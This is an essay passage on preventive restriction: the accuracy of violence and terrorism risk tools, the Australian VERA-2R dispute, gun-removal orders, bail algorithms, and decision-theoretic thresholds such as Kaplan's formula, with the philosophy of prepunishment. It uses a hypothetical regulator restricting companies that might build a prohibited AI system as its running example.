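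Typically, 91 per cent of the people whom the violence tools classed as low risk committed no violence. The tools seemed much better at identifying safe people than dangerous ones, in large part because most people in the samples did not offend at all.

In *A Critical Review of Research Methods*, a response to Fazel's review, Pistone (2012) proposed that assessors would do better if they also considered personality traits. The German results give this idea little support, since personality disorders and other diagnoses did not distinguish the people who committed serious new crimes from those who did not.

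A later review led by Fazel, *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022), looked at 11 tools that courts use. The usual measure of accuracy is the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen person who reoffends a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. In independent studies with more than 500 people, the tools achieved between 0.57 and 0.75. Small studies, and those with a tool's developers among the authors, tended to report better results. Most of the studies did not report how many false positives the tools produced, which is what a court most needs to know. *Violence risk assessment instruments in forensic psychiatric populations* (Ogonah, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed tools for patients leaving secure hospitals because the extent and quality of the evidence on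 these tools were also uncertain.

### Few released terrorists return to terrorism

Terrorism has a much lower base rate than ordinary violence, even among people who have already committed a terrorist offence. According to UK government figures, England and Wales released 196 terrorism offenders between 2013 and 2019, and six of them, about 3 per cent, were convicted of terrorism again. Thomas Renard, in *Overblown* (2020), studied 557 people convicted of jihadist terrorism in Belgium over 30 years and found that fewer than 5 per cent returned to it. Omi Hodwitz's *The Terrorism Recidivism Study* (2019) put the American rate at 1.6 per cent.

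American intelligence agencies report a higher rate for Guantanamo, where they have confirmed that about 17 per cent of former detainees returned to terrorism or insurgency. The agencies include people who fought in Afghanistan's civil war, and they confirm cases on a preponderance of the information, without requiring a conviction.

Police and probation officers watch many released terrorists closely, so these rates do not show how many would reoffend without supervision. Counting convictions also misses some of the worst cases. Usman Khan, who killed two people at Fishmongers' Hall a year after his release, was never convicted of the attack because police shot him dead.

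At a base rate of 3 per cent, even the accurate test described at the start of this section would be wrong about 64 per cent of the people it flagged. A rule as accurate as the one Steadman and Cocozza found for the Baxstrom patients would be wrong about 92 per cent.

### The Australian dispute over VERA-2R

Researchers can hardly build or test a tool for predicting terrorism because there are so few repeat offenders to study. Australian courts nevertheless rely on expert reports when they decide whether to keep convicted terrorists in prison after their sentences end. The government's experts have used a questionnaire called VERA-2R (Violent Extremism Risk Assessment, Version 2 Revised). An assessor rates 34 factors, such as commitment to a violent ideology and contact with extremists, notes 11 background details, such as mental disorders, and then judges the overall risk as low, moderate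 or high. The tool does not produce a probability, so a judge must decide whether a rating such as "moderate" amounts to an unacceptable risk.

In 2018 Australia's Department of Home Affairs commissioned Corner and Taylor, of the Australian National University, to evaluate VERA-2R and a second tool, Radar. They asked assessors to rate written descriptions of cases. *Testing the Reliability, Validity and Equity of Terrorism Risk Assessment Instruments* reports that VERA-2R predicted poorly and that agreement between assessors was unacceptably low with both tools. Radar predicted well, but probably in part because assessors relied on their own knowledge and experience instead of the tool.

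Corner and Taylor also wrote that nobody could reasonably expect either tool to predict better than chance. They inferred this from the weak research behind the tools' choice of factors, not from their experiment. They warned that the tools would probably perform differently in real use, and noted that a tool that predicts poorly may still help staff plan someone's supervision.

Belton and Cherney (2024), in *Testing the application of violent extremism risk assessment*, reached a different conclusion about reliability. After taking the department's training course, they separately used VERA-2R to rate the same 50 Australian extremists from public records. Their overall ratings agreed closely (0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But they were colleagues and had chosen the best-documented cases, so ordinary assessors may agree less.

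They concluded, much as Corner and Taylor had, that the tool's predictive validity was low. The tool should have had an advantage in their study, because 37 of the 50 people had already committed, attempted or planned violence, and the questionnaire asks whether the person has planned an attack or chosen a target. Neither study followed people after release to see what they did. In ANU Reporter's *Can science predict who's at risk of radicalising to violent extremism*, Corner said that current tools are retrospective and rely on anecdotal evidence from known cases.

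Home Affairs received Corner and Taylor's findings in May 2020 but did not disclose them. That December, a court ordered three more years of detention for Abdul Nacer Benbrika in a case where the validity of the risk assessment was a key issue. Grant Donaldson, who reviewed such laws as Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), noticed the study on Corner's web page and used his legal powers to obtain it in 2022 (Naylor, 2024, *That funny feeling in Division 105A of the Criminal Code*). The department continued to defend both tools, according to The New Daily (2023).

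In March 2023 Donaldson, Australia's Independent National Security Legislation Monitor (INSLM), recommended abolishing the detention of terrorists after their sentences end. He argued that research based on so few cases should not form a substantial part of the grounds for imprisoning anyone. In his report, *Division 105A (and related provisions) of the Criminal Code Act 1995 (Cth)*, he doubted "that anyone knows" whether these laws had made Australia safer. A prisoner may be dangerous even if the tool used to assess him is invalid, and the judge can still consider what he has done and said. But without the tool, the judge has little basis for saying how large the risk is, and the law requires the judge to be satisfied "to a high degree of probability" that the risk is unacceptable.

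Benbrika left prison in December 2023, when Justice Elizabeth Hollingworth replaced his detention with supervision in the community. The government's expert had rated his risk "moderate-low", and his own expert had called it "miniscule", but Hollingworth still found an unacceptable risk that he would radicalise others. She imposed one year of supervision instead of the three the government wanted, partly because she thought the government should not benefit from hiding the research. According to Cosoleto's *MCG terror plot*, another judge later extended the supervision by seven months.

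### Removing guns to prevent suicide

Researchers have come closer to measuring the balance of benefits and mistakes for a much milder restriction, the extreme risk protection order. This court order temporarily takes away the guns of someone likely to harm themselves or others. *Extreme Risk Laws Save Lives*, from Everytown, a group that campaigns for gun control, lists laws allowing these orders in 21 American states and Washington, DC, as of July 2026. The authorities must typically prove the danger by clear and convincing evidence, and in most states an order lasts at most a year.

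Swanson, Zeoli and colleagues (2024), in *Suicide Prevention Effects of Extreme Risk Protection Order Laws in Four States*, matched 4,583 people subject to extreme risk protection orders to death records. Over about two years, 45 of them died by suicide, 20 with a gun and 25 by other means. The researchers then estimated how many more would have died without the orders.

About 90 per cent of people who attempt suicide with a gun die, compared with about 2 per cent of those who overdose on drugs. One death by overdose therefore suggests about 50 attempts. From the known fatality rate for each method, the researchers estimated that the 25 deaths without guns represented 794 attempts. They assumed that 39 per cent of those attempts would have involved a gun if the person had still owned one. On that assumption, about 315 people would have died instead of 45, so the orders prevented roughly 269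 suicides, or one for every 17 orders.

The result depends heavily on the 39 per cent figure. A newer estimate from California puts it at 28 per cent, which raises the number of orders per life saved to 23 or 24. For the 2,850 people whose court papers mentioned suicide, the estimate was 13 orders per life saved using 39 per cent and 18 using 28 per cent. Earlier studies in Connecticut and Indiana found one life saved for every 10 to 20 orders.

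The calculation is also sensitive to a handful of deaths. Poisoning and cutting have a fatality rate of about 1 per cent, so the calculation counts each death from them as 100 attempts. One fewer such death would have reduced the estimate of lives saved by about 35, and changed the result from one life for every 17 orders to one for every 20. Swanson and colleagues could not calculate a margin of error.

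Even if the estimate is right, the other 16 orders were not all mistakes. Some of those people tried to kill themselves by a less deadly method and survived, and others may have been a danger to someone else. But the 4,583 people made only an estimated 816 suicide attempts, so most of them probably did not attempt suicide during the study. Whether these odds justify taking someone's guns for a year depends on how one weighs the harm of taking guns from someone who is not dangerous against the harm of leaving them with someone who is.

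The researchers could make this estimate because the restriction is mild. People whose guns were taken still lived at home and could still attempt suicide, and the methods they used were evidence of what might have happened if they had kept their guns. Detention would have prevented most of those attempts, so the researchers would have had much less evidence.

### Why the mistakes are hard to see

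If a released person carries out an attack, the release is known to have been a mistake, but a restricted person cannot show that he would have been harmless. Anderson made this point about control orders, and it applies to any preventive restriction. Mistaken restrictions do not show up in an authority's overall record either.

Suppose two regulators each restrict 100 companies to stop them from building a prohibited system. Without the restrictions, 80 of the first regulator's companies would have built it, but only five of the second's. If the restrictions work, both regulators can report that none of the companies built it, although the first restricted 20 companies by mistake and the second restricted 95. A record with no violations therefore does not show how many of the restricted companies were dangerous.

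Donaldson illustrated the problem with Philip K. Dick's 1956 story "The Minority Report", in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. The head of the programme admits that the prisoners can "eternally claim they are innocent". In the story, the police believe their predictions are almost perfect.

Each attack by someone left free gives officials a reason to restrict more people, but they see no comparable event when they have restricted too many. Swanson's study and the court-ordered releases in New York and Germany provide some of the missing evidence of excessive restriction. An authority could collect its own evidence by releasing a random sample of the people it considers dangerous, but few ministers would agree to do this with suspected terrorists.

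### Can better algorithms solve the problem?

Many of these predictions came from clinicians or simple scoring tools, so a modern algorithm might do much better. The best-known evidence is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), in which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined hundreds of thousands of bail decisions in New York City. Judges there were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict this from the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age.

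The researchers also had to account for missing evidence, since nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released more people than others. The researchers therefore started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, whose outcomes they knew. They used the algorithm to choose which of these defendants to jail as well, until the overall jailing rate matched a stricter judge's. They then compared the algorithm's choices with that judge's.

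By the study's estimate, the algorithm could have reduced failures to appear by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or jailed up to 42 per cent fewer people without any more failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the riskiest 1 per cent of defendants, and more than half of those released failed to appear. So the judges were jailing many people who would have returned to court while releasing others who were much more likely to miss it.

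Later research has supported part of this result. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than a bail algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10 per cent did better. But in Virginia, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that giving judges risk scores at sentencing did not detectably reduce imprisonment or reoffending, partly because judges often departed from the recommendations.

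More data and more complex models do not always make predictions much more accurate. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) found that COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, predicted reoffending with about 65 per cent accuracy. A formula using only age and number of previous convictions did equally well, as did groups of untrained people recruited online. In a competition that Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams used thousands of facts about families to predict outcomes such as eviction and children's school grades. The best models were only slightly better than a formula with four variables.

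Today's AI systems can also read messages, accounts and technical plans, which those models could not use. These can contain individualised evidence, such as a company's internal decision to build a prohibited system, that could multiply the odds of a violation far more than a criminal record does. So the older results do not limit how accurate predictions can become.

Someone would still have to test the algorithm's accuracy, which is very difficult when violations are rare. Kleinberg's team had plenty of examples because missing a court date is common. Suppose that one company in 10,000 would build a prohibited system, and that an algorithm would catch 90 per cent of such companies. A flagged company would be more likely dangerous than not only if the algorithm wrongly flagged fewer than one in about 11,000 harmless companies.

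The algorithm would have to be tested on many harmless companies, even if it raised no false alarms. As a rule of thumb, if a test produces no false alarms in *n* harmless cases, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of false alarms is below 3/*n*. Confirming a rate of one in 11,000 would therefore take about 33,000 harmless companies. If only 1,000 companies buy chips on a large enough scale, the algorithm could raise no false alarms on any of them and still have a true false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, only about 3 per cent of the companies it flagged would be dangerous.

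## How high should the threshold be, given the cost of each error?

A 3 per cent chance that a flagged company will build a prohibited system could justify inspecting the company but not closing it. The probability needed to justify each measure depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In 1968 John Kaplan, a law professor at Stanford, turned this idea into a formula for criminal trials, and later writers have applied it to predictions.

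### Kaplan's formula

Let *p* be the probability that an actor will commit the violation if left alone, *C* the cost of restricting a harmless actor, and *H* the cost of failing to restrict a harmful one. If the regulator restricts the actor, there is a 1 − *p* chance that this is a mistake, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. If it does nothing, the expected cost is *pH*. Restricting is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

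*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio is taken to mean that a mistaken conviction is ten times as bad as a mistaken acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50 per cent, which matches the balance of probabilities. If missing a harmful actor is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if it is ten thousand times as bad, to about 0.01 per cent. These are risk thresholds, so they apply to *p*, the overall probability after allowing for any doubts about the evidence.

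Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, compares legal decisions with medical ones. A doctor would not operate just because a patient was more likely than not to have a disease, but would also consider how much surgery would help a sick patient and harm a healthy one. Kaplow notes that high stakes do not by themselves justify a high threshold, because the threshold depends on the ratio between the harms of the two errors, and multiplying both by the same number leaves that ratio unchanged. By the same logic, the argument in *Addington* that a psychiatric patient has more to lose than a party to a money dispute supports a higher standard only if the harm from a mistaken release rises proportionally less.

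Kaplan thought the necessary probability should vary with the crime and even with the defendant, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, shows how much it can vary for a single type of restriction. If detaining someone for a few days might prevent a murder, missing a murderer could be ten times as bad as a needless detention, and the threshold would be 9 per cent. If the detention lasts two years and the feared crime is an assault that leaves the victim mostly unhurt, a needless detention could be ten times as bad as missing an attacker, and the threshold would be 91 per cent.

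### Costs to dangerous people, and restrictions that fail

Kaplan's formula counts only mistakes, but correct decisions also have benefits and harms. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional lawyer at Harvard, proposed a version in 1971 that includes all four possible outcomes, although he argued in *Trial by Mathematics* that the usefulness of such methods in court had been greatly exaggerated. In Jellema's example from criminal trials, a correct conviction is worth 1, a correct acquittal 0, a mistaken acquittal −1 and a mistaken conviction −10. The threshold is then 83 per cent, instead of the 91 per cent that Kaplan's formula gives, even though a mistaken conviction is still ten times as bad as a mistaken acquittal.

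For preventive restrictions, the biggest omission is the cost to people who really are dangerous. A jury may disregard what prison will do to a murderer if it thinks he deserves to be there, but someone facing a preventive restriction has not yet committed the violation. If the restriction costs every target *C*, dangerous or not, it is worthwhile only when *pH* is greater than *C*, so the threshold becomes *C*/*H*. With *H* at nine times *C*, this raises the threshold only from 10 per cent to 11. With Blackstone's ratio, the threshold would be 1,000 per cent, so no prediction could justify the restriction, which is the right result because the restriction would do ten units of harm to prevent one. Blackstone's ratio was meant for punishment and does not transfer to prevention.

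Restrictions also fail to prevent some violations. A company that loses its chips may rent computing power abroad, and a man under curfew can commit a crime during the day. If a restriction prevents only a share *e* of the violations that would otherwise happen, Kaplan's threshold rises to *C* / (*C* + *eH*).

| Relative cost of the two mistakes | Restriction always works | Works half the time | Works one time in ten |
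|---|---|---|---|
| Restricting a harmless actor is ten times as bad | 91% | 95% | 99% |
| Equally bad | 50% | 67% | 91% |
| Missing a harmful actor is nine times as bad | 10% | 18% | 53% |
| Missing a harmful actor is ten thousand times as bad | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Sometimes researchers can estimate *p* and *e* together. Swanson estimates that gun-removal orders prevent one suicide for every 17 issued. If that is right, and suicide is the only harm at issue, the orders are worthwhile as long as taking guns from 17 people does less harm than one suicide.

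### What do people think the mistakes cost?

For *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022), Stevenson and Mayson asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. They wanted respondents to imagine themselves in both positions, so that nobody could favour one side. The median respondent thought a day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Answers were similar across race, sex and social class, and among people who had been in jail or been victims of crime.

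Stevenson and Mayson begin by asking whether to jail ten people for 30 days each to prevent one armed robbery. By the median answers, jailing them would do as much harm as ten aggravated assaults. They also cite research on a common risk tool, in which only 2.5 per cent of the highest-risk defendants were rearrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to prevent one violent rearrest. If that offence is an aggravated assault, the detention is worthwhile only if a month of a defendant's life counts for at most a fortieth as much as a month of anyone else's.

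Rearrests miss many crimes, but even if the true rate were four times as high, jailing ten people to prevent one assault would fail the same test. Murder could change the result, since few people would consider any number of days in jail as bad as being killed. The survey also leaves out effects on families and the wider public, though Stevenson and Mayson expect these on both sides of the comparison. They conclude that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to jail before trial on these grounds. In *Virtually no one is dangerous enough to justify jail*, Mayson accepts that rare cases of acute danger may exist and argues that measures short of confinement should be enough in almost all others.

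Other surveys have found much less agreement. In *Constraints on Restraints* (2011), Scurich and John asked former patients and psychiatrists about the straps and other devices that psychiatric hospitals use to stop patients from moving. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Kaplan's formula turns these answers into thresholds of 99.3 per cent for the patients and 12.5 per cent for the psychiatrists.

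Each group had reason to care more about one mistake, since former patients might remember being strapped down and psychiatrists have to deal with the violence. But people without an obvious stake disagree too. Mossman and Hart (1993), in *How Bad Is Civil Commitment?*, asked people to compare a knife attack with various periods in a state psychiatric hospital, and the answers varied so much that an average would have been misleading. Monahan and Silver (2003), in *Judicial decision thresholds for violence risk management*, asked 26 judges how dangerous someone should be before a court commits them for a short time. Their thresholds ranged from 1 to 56 per cent. Under Kaplan's formula, a judge who chose 1 per cent was treating a mistaken release as 99 times as bad as a needless commitment, while one who chose 56 per cent was treating it as slightly less bad.

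Writing about civil commitment in 2010, Scurich and John argued that judges' discretion alone does not justify departing from society's weighing of these costs. That is hard to enforce when society has no settled view. Jellema therefore proposes that lawmakers estimate the costs, calculate a threshold, and revise the estimates if the threshold seems unreasonable. He tries this on an imaginary law that lets courts send repeat violent offenders to a treatment centre for up to two years. He first treats a missed offender as ten times as bad as a needless detention and gets a threshold of about 10 per cent, which he thinks is far too low. He then decides that a needless detention is 70 per cent as bad as a missed offender, which raises the threshold to 52 per cent.

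Someone who already wants a threshold of 50 per cent can always find weights for the two errors that produce it. But Jellema has an independent reason for his revision, since the ten-to-one ratio came from a remark about detaining people for three days to prevent a killing. Lawmakers who use the method also have to disclose their assumptions. A minister who proposes to close companies at a 1 per cent risk would have to say that a missed violation is about 100 times as bad as a needless closure, and opponents could challenge that claim.

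### How the threshold changes behaviour

The calculation so far assumes that the threshold doesn't affect how people behave, which Kaplow argues is often wrong. When authorities need less evidence to impose a penalty, people considering harmful acts are more likely to be deterred, but people considering harmless ones may also give them up for fear of being penalized by mistake. Kaplow calls this second effect chilling. The best threshold for penalties depends on how many people in each group are close to changing their minds, which has little to do with whether any particular defendant is probably guilty.

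Kaplow considers licences and other rules about future conduct closer to medical decisions, because the authority is deciding directly what may happen next. An examiner should be much surer that a driver is safe before licensing him to carry hazardous chemicals than before giving him an ordinary licence. But many of these rules also affect behaviour in advance. A drug company will spend less on research if it expects regulators to reject the resulting drug.

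Suppose that missing a dangerous company is nine times as bad as restricting a harmless one, and that the regulator lowers its threshold from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. It now restricts another 100 companies, 15 of which are dangerous. If *C* is the harm done by restricting one harmless company, the change prevents 135*C* of harm and causes 85*C*. But if 80 harmless companies abandon lawful projects because they fear the new rule, and each loses as much as a restricted company would, the harm caused rises to 165*C* and the change does more harm than good. If five dangerous companies also give up because of the rule, the harm prevented rises to 180*C* and the lower threshold is worthwhile again.

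A threshold can deter people only if they can change whatever makes them look dangerous. People can't change their age to improve a risk score, but a company can avoid hiring certain engineers. A harmless company may then go without engineers it needs, while a dangerous one may hire them through a subsidiary, which would also make the prediction less accurate.

Raising the threshold can even increase the number of mistakes. Kaplow explains that if harmless people fear penalties less, more of them will take part in the activity, so more will come before a tribunal that sometimes makes mistakes. Those extra mistakes may be worth accepting, because the people who took part were free to do something useful.

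### Tribe's case against preventive detention

In 1970 President Nixon's attorney general, John Mitchell, was promoting a plan to let judges detain dangerous defendants before trial. Tribe attacked it that year in *An Ounce of Detention*, arguing that American criminal law normally prevented crime by threatening to punish people afterwards, not by imprisoning them first, and that the plan could begin a profound change.

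Unlike detention, the threat of punishment can stop many crimes without anyone having to predict who would commit them, so people who were never going to offend keep their freedom. This advantage is large for ordinary crimes that the threat of prison can deter, but small when potential offenders expect to die in an attack or do not believe that what they are building is dangerous.

Tribe also worried about officials deceiving themselves. In the Big Think interview *Laurence Tribe on the Preventative State*, he called mistaken detention a "self-fulfilling prophecy", because the detained man does no harm. These hidden mistakes are likely to make estimates of *p* in Kaplan's formula rise over time, and using the formula carefully does not prevent this.

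An article in The New York Review of Books disputed a common assumption among the plan's opponents that confining people because of predictions was unprecedented. The history of civil commitment supports the article, but precedent does not show that the earlier predictions were accurate. The attacks of September 2001 made Tribe's position harder to defend. According to *When to Hold ‘Em*, an opinion piece in The New York Sun, he was among the prominent lawyers who began to consider preventive detention seriously because terrorists were now trying to kill civilians in very large numbers.

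### When the feared harm is a catastrophe

In November 2001, American officials worried that Pakistani nuclear scientists might be helping al-Qaeda. Ron Suskind reports in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) that Vice President Dick Cheney said the government should respond to even a 1 per cent chance of this as though it were a certainty.

Under Kaplan's formula, a threshold of 1 per cent means that missing the threat is 99 times as bad as acting needlessly. A nuclear explosion in a city is much more than 99 times as bad as needlessly questioning a few scientists, so the formula would justify questioning them at well below 1 per cent. But each response needs its own threshold, and the doctrine's mistake is to respond to a small chance as though it were a certainty. Suppose that a military attack would do a twentieth as much harm as the disaster it might prevent. The attack would be worthwhile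 if the disaster were certain, but not at a probability of 1 per cent, because the threshold for attacking is nearly 5 per cent.

Even when applied properly, the formula can justify severe restrictions on almost no evidence if the possible harm is large enough. If a prohibited AI system might kill millions of people, a regulator could claim that missing the company that builds it would be a million times as bad as wrongly closing a harmless one. The regulator could then close any company with more than a one-in-a-million chance of building the system. Hardly any company with enough chips could prove that its risk was lower, and nobody can reliably distinguish one chance in a million from one in ten million.

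### Adding up the mistakes

When violations are rare, nearly everyone the regulator restricts will be harmless, but the formula already includes the harm from these mistakes. Suppose that each of 1,000 chip buyers has a 0.02 per cent chance of building the prohibited system, and that missing one who would build it is ten thousand times as bad as closing a harmless company. Closing all 1,000 does about 1,000*C* of harm and prevents an expected 2,000*C*. Both totals grow in proportion to the number of buyers, so the large number of mistakes does not change the result.

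Mistaken restrictions need to be assessed together when their total cost is not proportional to their number. Closing one company may barely affect its customers, who can go elsewhere, but closing all 1,000 could leave hospitals and banks without services they need. If that made the total cost ten times as high, it would be 10,000, and the closures would no longer be worthwhile, though they would be again if the catastrophe were a hundred times as bad. A regulator should therefore assess a threshold by the effect of restricting every company above it.

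### Counting abuse

A low threshold also makes it easier for a government to restrict its opponents. Kaplow thinks strict requirements are especially valuable in political cases, because a government can concentrate its resources on a few people and may fabricate evidence. But a strict rule is hard to limit to political cases, because corruption prosecutions may look the same to an outsider. A government that wants to fight corruption needs to win those prosecutions.

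Taylor, in *Let's Not Allow a Fiat to Undermine the Bill of Rights*, writes that history shows preventive detention is prone to abuse, citing the detention of 110,000 Japanese Americans during the Second World War. He still thinks well-drafted laws could control the danger. Mistakes can be this large when officials restrict a whole group instead of assessing individuals.

Suppose some officials will abuse a low threshold, adding an average cost of *a* to each restriction. Kaplan's threshold then becomes (*C* + *a*) / (*C* + *H*). If *H* is ten thousand times *C*, abuse would have to cost about 99 times as much as a mistaken restriction to raise the threshold from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent. Abuse of inspections is unlikely to cost that much, although abuse of a power to close any company or newspaper might.

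The calculation changes if the restriction could itself cause a catastrophe. Seizing chips in another country might start a war, and an authority powerful enough to stop every dangerous project might establish a permanent dictatorship. If a restriction has a probability *q* of causing a disaster as bad as the one it is meant to prevent, it is worthwhile only if *pe* is greater than *q*, even before counting its other drawbacks. The size of the disaster no longer matters because it is the same on both sides, so a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe doesn't justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one. This is a strong argument against a very low threshold for the most powerful restrictions, but *q* is as hard to estimate as *p*, and it may be close to zero for an ordinary inspection.

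### Choosing milder measures

According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, a weakness of Kaplan's approach is that a court cannot find someone partly liable in proportion to the probability of guilt. A regulator, however, can choose a milder measure.

Suppose an inspection costs 1 unit and prevents 60 per cent of violations, while seizing the chips costs 50 units and prevents 90 per cent. This time the cost falls on every company, dangerous or not. A violation would do 1,000 units of harm, and the regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of one. Inspection prevents expected harm of 60, for a net benefit of 59. Seizure prevents expected harm of 90, for a net benefit of only 40. Seizure's extra protection outweighs its extra cost only if the risk is above about 16 per cent. Comparing seizure only with doing nothing would have given a threshold of less than 6 per cent.

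But if a violation would do 10 million units of harm, the regulator should prefer seizure whenever the risk is above about 0.0016 per cent. When the potential harm is large enough, even a small improvement in protection outweighs a preference for mild measures.

The case for mild measures is stronger when the regulator can act more than once. If an inspection reveals a plan to build the prohibited system, the regulator can then seize the chips. Immediate seizure adds little protection if inspectors would almost always find such a plan in time. Inspection works when a dangerous project takes months and leaves physical evidence, but not when the company could finish before the inspectors arrive or hide the work from them. Reversible measures also help, though returning the chips after a year does not restore the customers the company lost.

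### Discounting weak estimates

An official who says there is a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe may only mean that he cannot rule it out. A regulator can check such estimates by looking at many of them together. If analysts give each of 2,000 leads a 1 per cent chance of being real, about 20 should turn out to be real. If only two do, the actual rate is about 0.1 per cent, and the regulator should use that figure instead. Investigators can often establish whether a plot or project existed, so the regulator can make this check without waiting for a catastrophe.

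Vars (2012), in *Delineating Sexual Dangerousness*, allows for the margin of error in a tool that predicts sexual offending. Jellema explains that a court would need a predicted risk of at least 65 per cent to be 90 per cent confident that someone's risk is above 50 per cent. A less accurate tool would require a larger margin.

Jellema also reports the objection that uncertainty about a risk is as much a reason to raise the estimate as to lower it. That is correct for an estimate chosen at random, but officials receive thousands of warnings and pay most attention to the worst. The most alarming estimates are likely to include the ones that are too high by mistake, which justifies reducing them by an amount that investigators can learn from past warnings.

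The estimate of harm, *H*, should be the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that the prohibited system would cause it. Suppose a regulator thinks the catastrophe would be a million times as bad as a mistaken closure, but that the system would cause it only one time in a hundred. It should then set *H* at ten thousand times *C*, the cost of a mistaken closure. Without this discount, anyone could justify any restriction by describing a larger disaster. But even an honestly discounted *H* can be large enough to make the threshold very low. When *H* is ten thousand times *C*, the threshold is roughly 0.01 per cent, so a 1 per cent risk would have to fall a hundredfold to reach it.

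### Limiting what suspicion can justify

A legislature could instead set a limit that applies regardless of the formula's result. It might allow inspections and a two-week freeze on suspicion, but require individualised evidence of a plan to build the prohibited system before the regulator could close a company. English law once had a similar rule for courts ordering people to give a financial guarantee of good behaviour or go to jail. *Preventive Confinement*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, cites a 1952 ruling that a court needed proof of "something actually done", not just a prediction.

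A limit like this can make sense even to someone who cares only about consequences. The MIT notes suggest judging a decision procedure by its effects when people use it repeatedly. If officials tend to overestimate small risks and rarely discover their mistakes, a fixed limit may produce better results than letting them calculate the risk in each case. Harmless companies also know what they can safely do under a fixed limit, which reduces the chilling effect that Kaplow describes.

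But under this limit, many small risks can add up to a large one. Suppose again that 1,000 companies each have a 0.02 per cent chance of building the prohibited system, and that the regulator cannot find enough evidence against any of them. If the risks are independent and all the companies stay open, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one will build it. If the regulator has overestimated each risk by a factor of 100, the real chance is only about 0.2 per cent. The case for a strict limit therefore depends largely on how much officials exaggerate very small risks, and on whether inspections would expose a real project before the company finished it.

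## Is it unjust to restrain someone even if the prediction is right?

The calculation of harms and benefits counts every correct restriction as a gain. But someone who has not yet done anything wrong might object to being restricted even if the prediction about him is correct. If that objection is sound, no amount of evidence for the prediction can answer it. Even if the regulator knew that the chip company would build the prohibited system unless someone stopped it, the managers could still argue that nobody may act against them until they break the law.

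### Punishing before the crime

In 1992 the philosopher Christopher New imagined that the traffic police know a man will break the speed limit tomorrow and give him a ticket today. Philosophers call this prepunishment. New expected most people to think it was wrong and called their reaction "mere prejudice", according to *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment* (Greene, 2022).

The obvious objection is that punishing the driver before he speeds is wrong because he is still innocent. New replied that this depends on what "innocent" means. If it describes someone who never commits the offence, the driver is not innocent. If it describes someone who has not committed the offence yet, the objection works only if the timing matters, which is the point in dispute.

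Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* defends New's conclusion. Some theories of retribution hold that a person's suffering over a lifetime should match his wrongdoing, which makes the order of crime and punishment irrelevant. People also seem to deserve things because of what they are going to do. A soldier who volunteers for a suicide mission deserves praise before he leaves, and if he backs out, many would say he never deserved it. Unlike praise, though, a night in prison cannot be taken back.

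Saul Smilansky, another philosopher, replied to New in 1994 that the driver can still decide not to speed, and that respecting him as a moral agent means treating him as someone who may still obey the law. Punishing him in advance treats his decision as already made, and so ignores what Smilansky called a "window of moral opportunity". New replied that if the police know the driver won't change his mind, giving him the chance is "no more than an empty gesture". Kaiserman adds that a man with a time machine could, in one sense, undo a crime he has committed, but that this is no reason to let him off if he is never going to use the machine.

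New's reply works only if the police know what the driver will do, and New accepted that people may never know enough to practise prepunishment. If the police are 90 per cent sure, waiting serves a purpose, because it spares the one driver in ten who would have kept to the limit. Smilansky's argument is therefore hard to defend if predictions are perfect. It is strong when predictions can be wrong, as all real ones can, but it is then largely an argument about mistakes.

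### Does a restriction escape the objection?

Kaiserman distinguishes prepunishment from preventive detention. In his version of New's example, a sheriff jails the driver for one night and releases him in the morning, and the driver then speeds as predicted. If the sheriff had held him long enough to prevent the offence, there would have been no offence to punish. A preventive restriction therefore does not depend on claiming that its target deserves to suffer, so the rule against punishing the innocent does not forbid it. But a restriction labelled preventive can still count as punishment. The European court treated M's detention in Germany as a penalty partly because he lived much like a prisoner.

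Smilansky's argument is harder to answer. The driver who spent a night in jail can still choose to drive slowly, but a company without chips can't choose whether to build the prohibited system. Zedner, in *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, also doubts that the two practices are separate. She says punishment in advance unavoidably follows from acting against crimes before they happen, and objects that it denies people the chance to remain innocent.

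But people have no general right to an opportunity to do harm. Ferzan (2014), in *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence*, points out that nobody worries much when an employer blocks websites that the staff would never have visited. Measures like that apply to everyone. A preventive order is more objectionable because it marks out one person as untrustworthy and usually removes many harmless choices along with the harmful one. Detaining a man to prevent a robbery also stops him from going to work or putting his children to bed. The objection is therefore much stronger against confining the company's managers than against taking its chips.

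### The presumption of harmlessness

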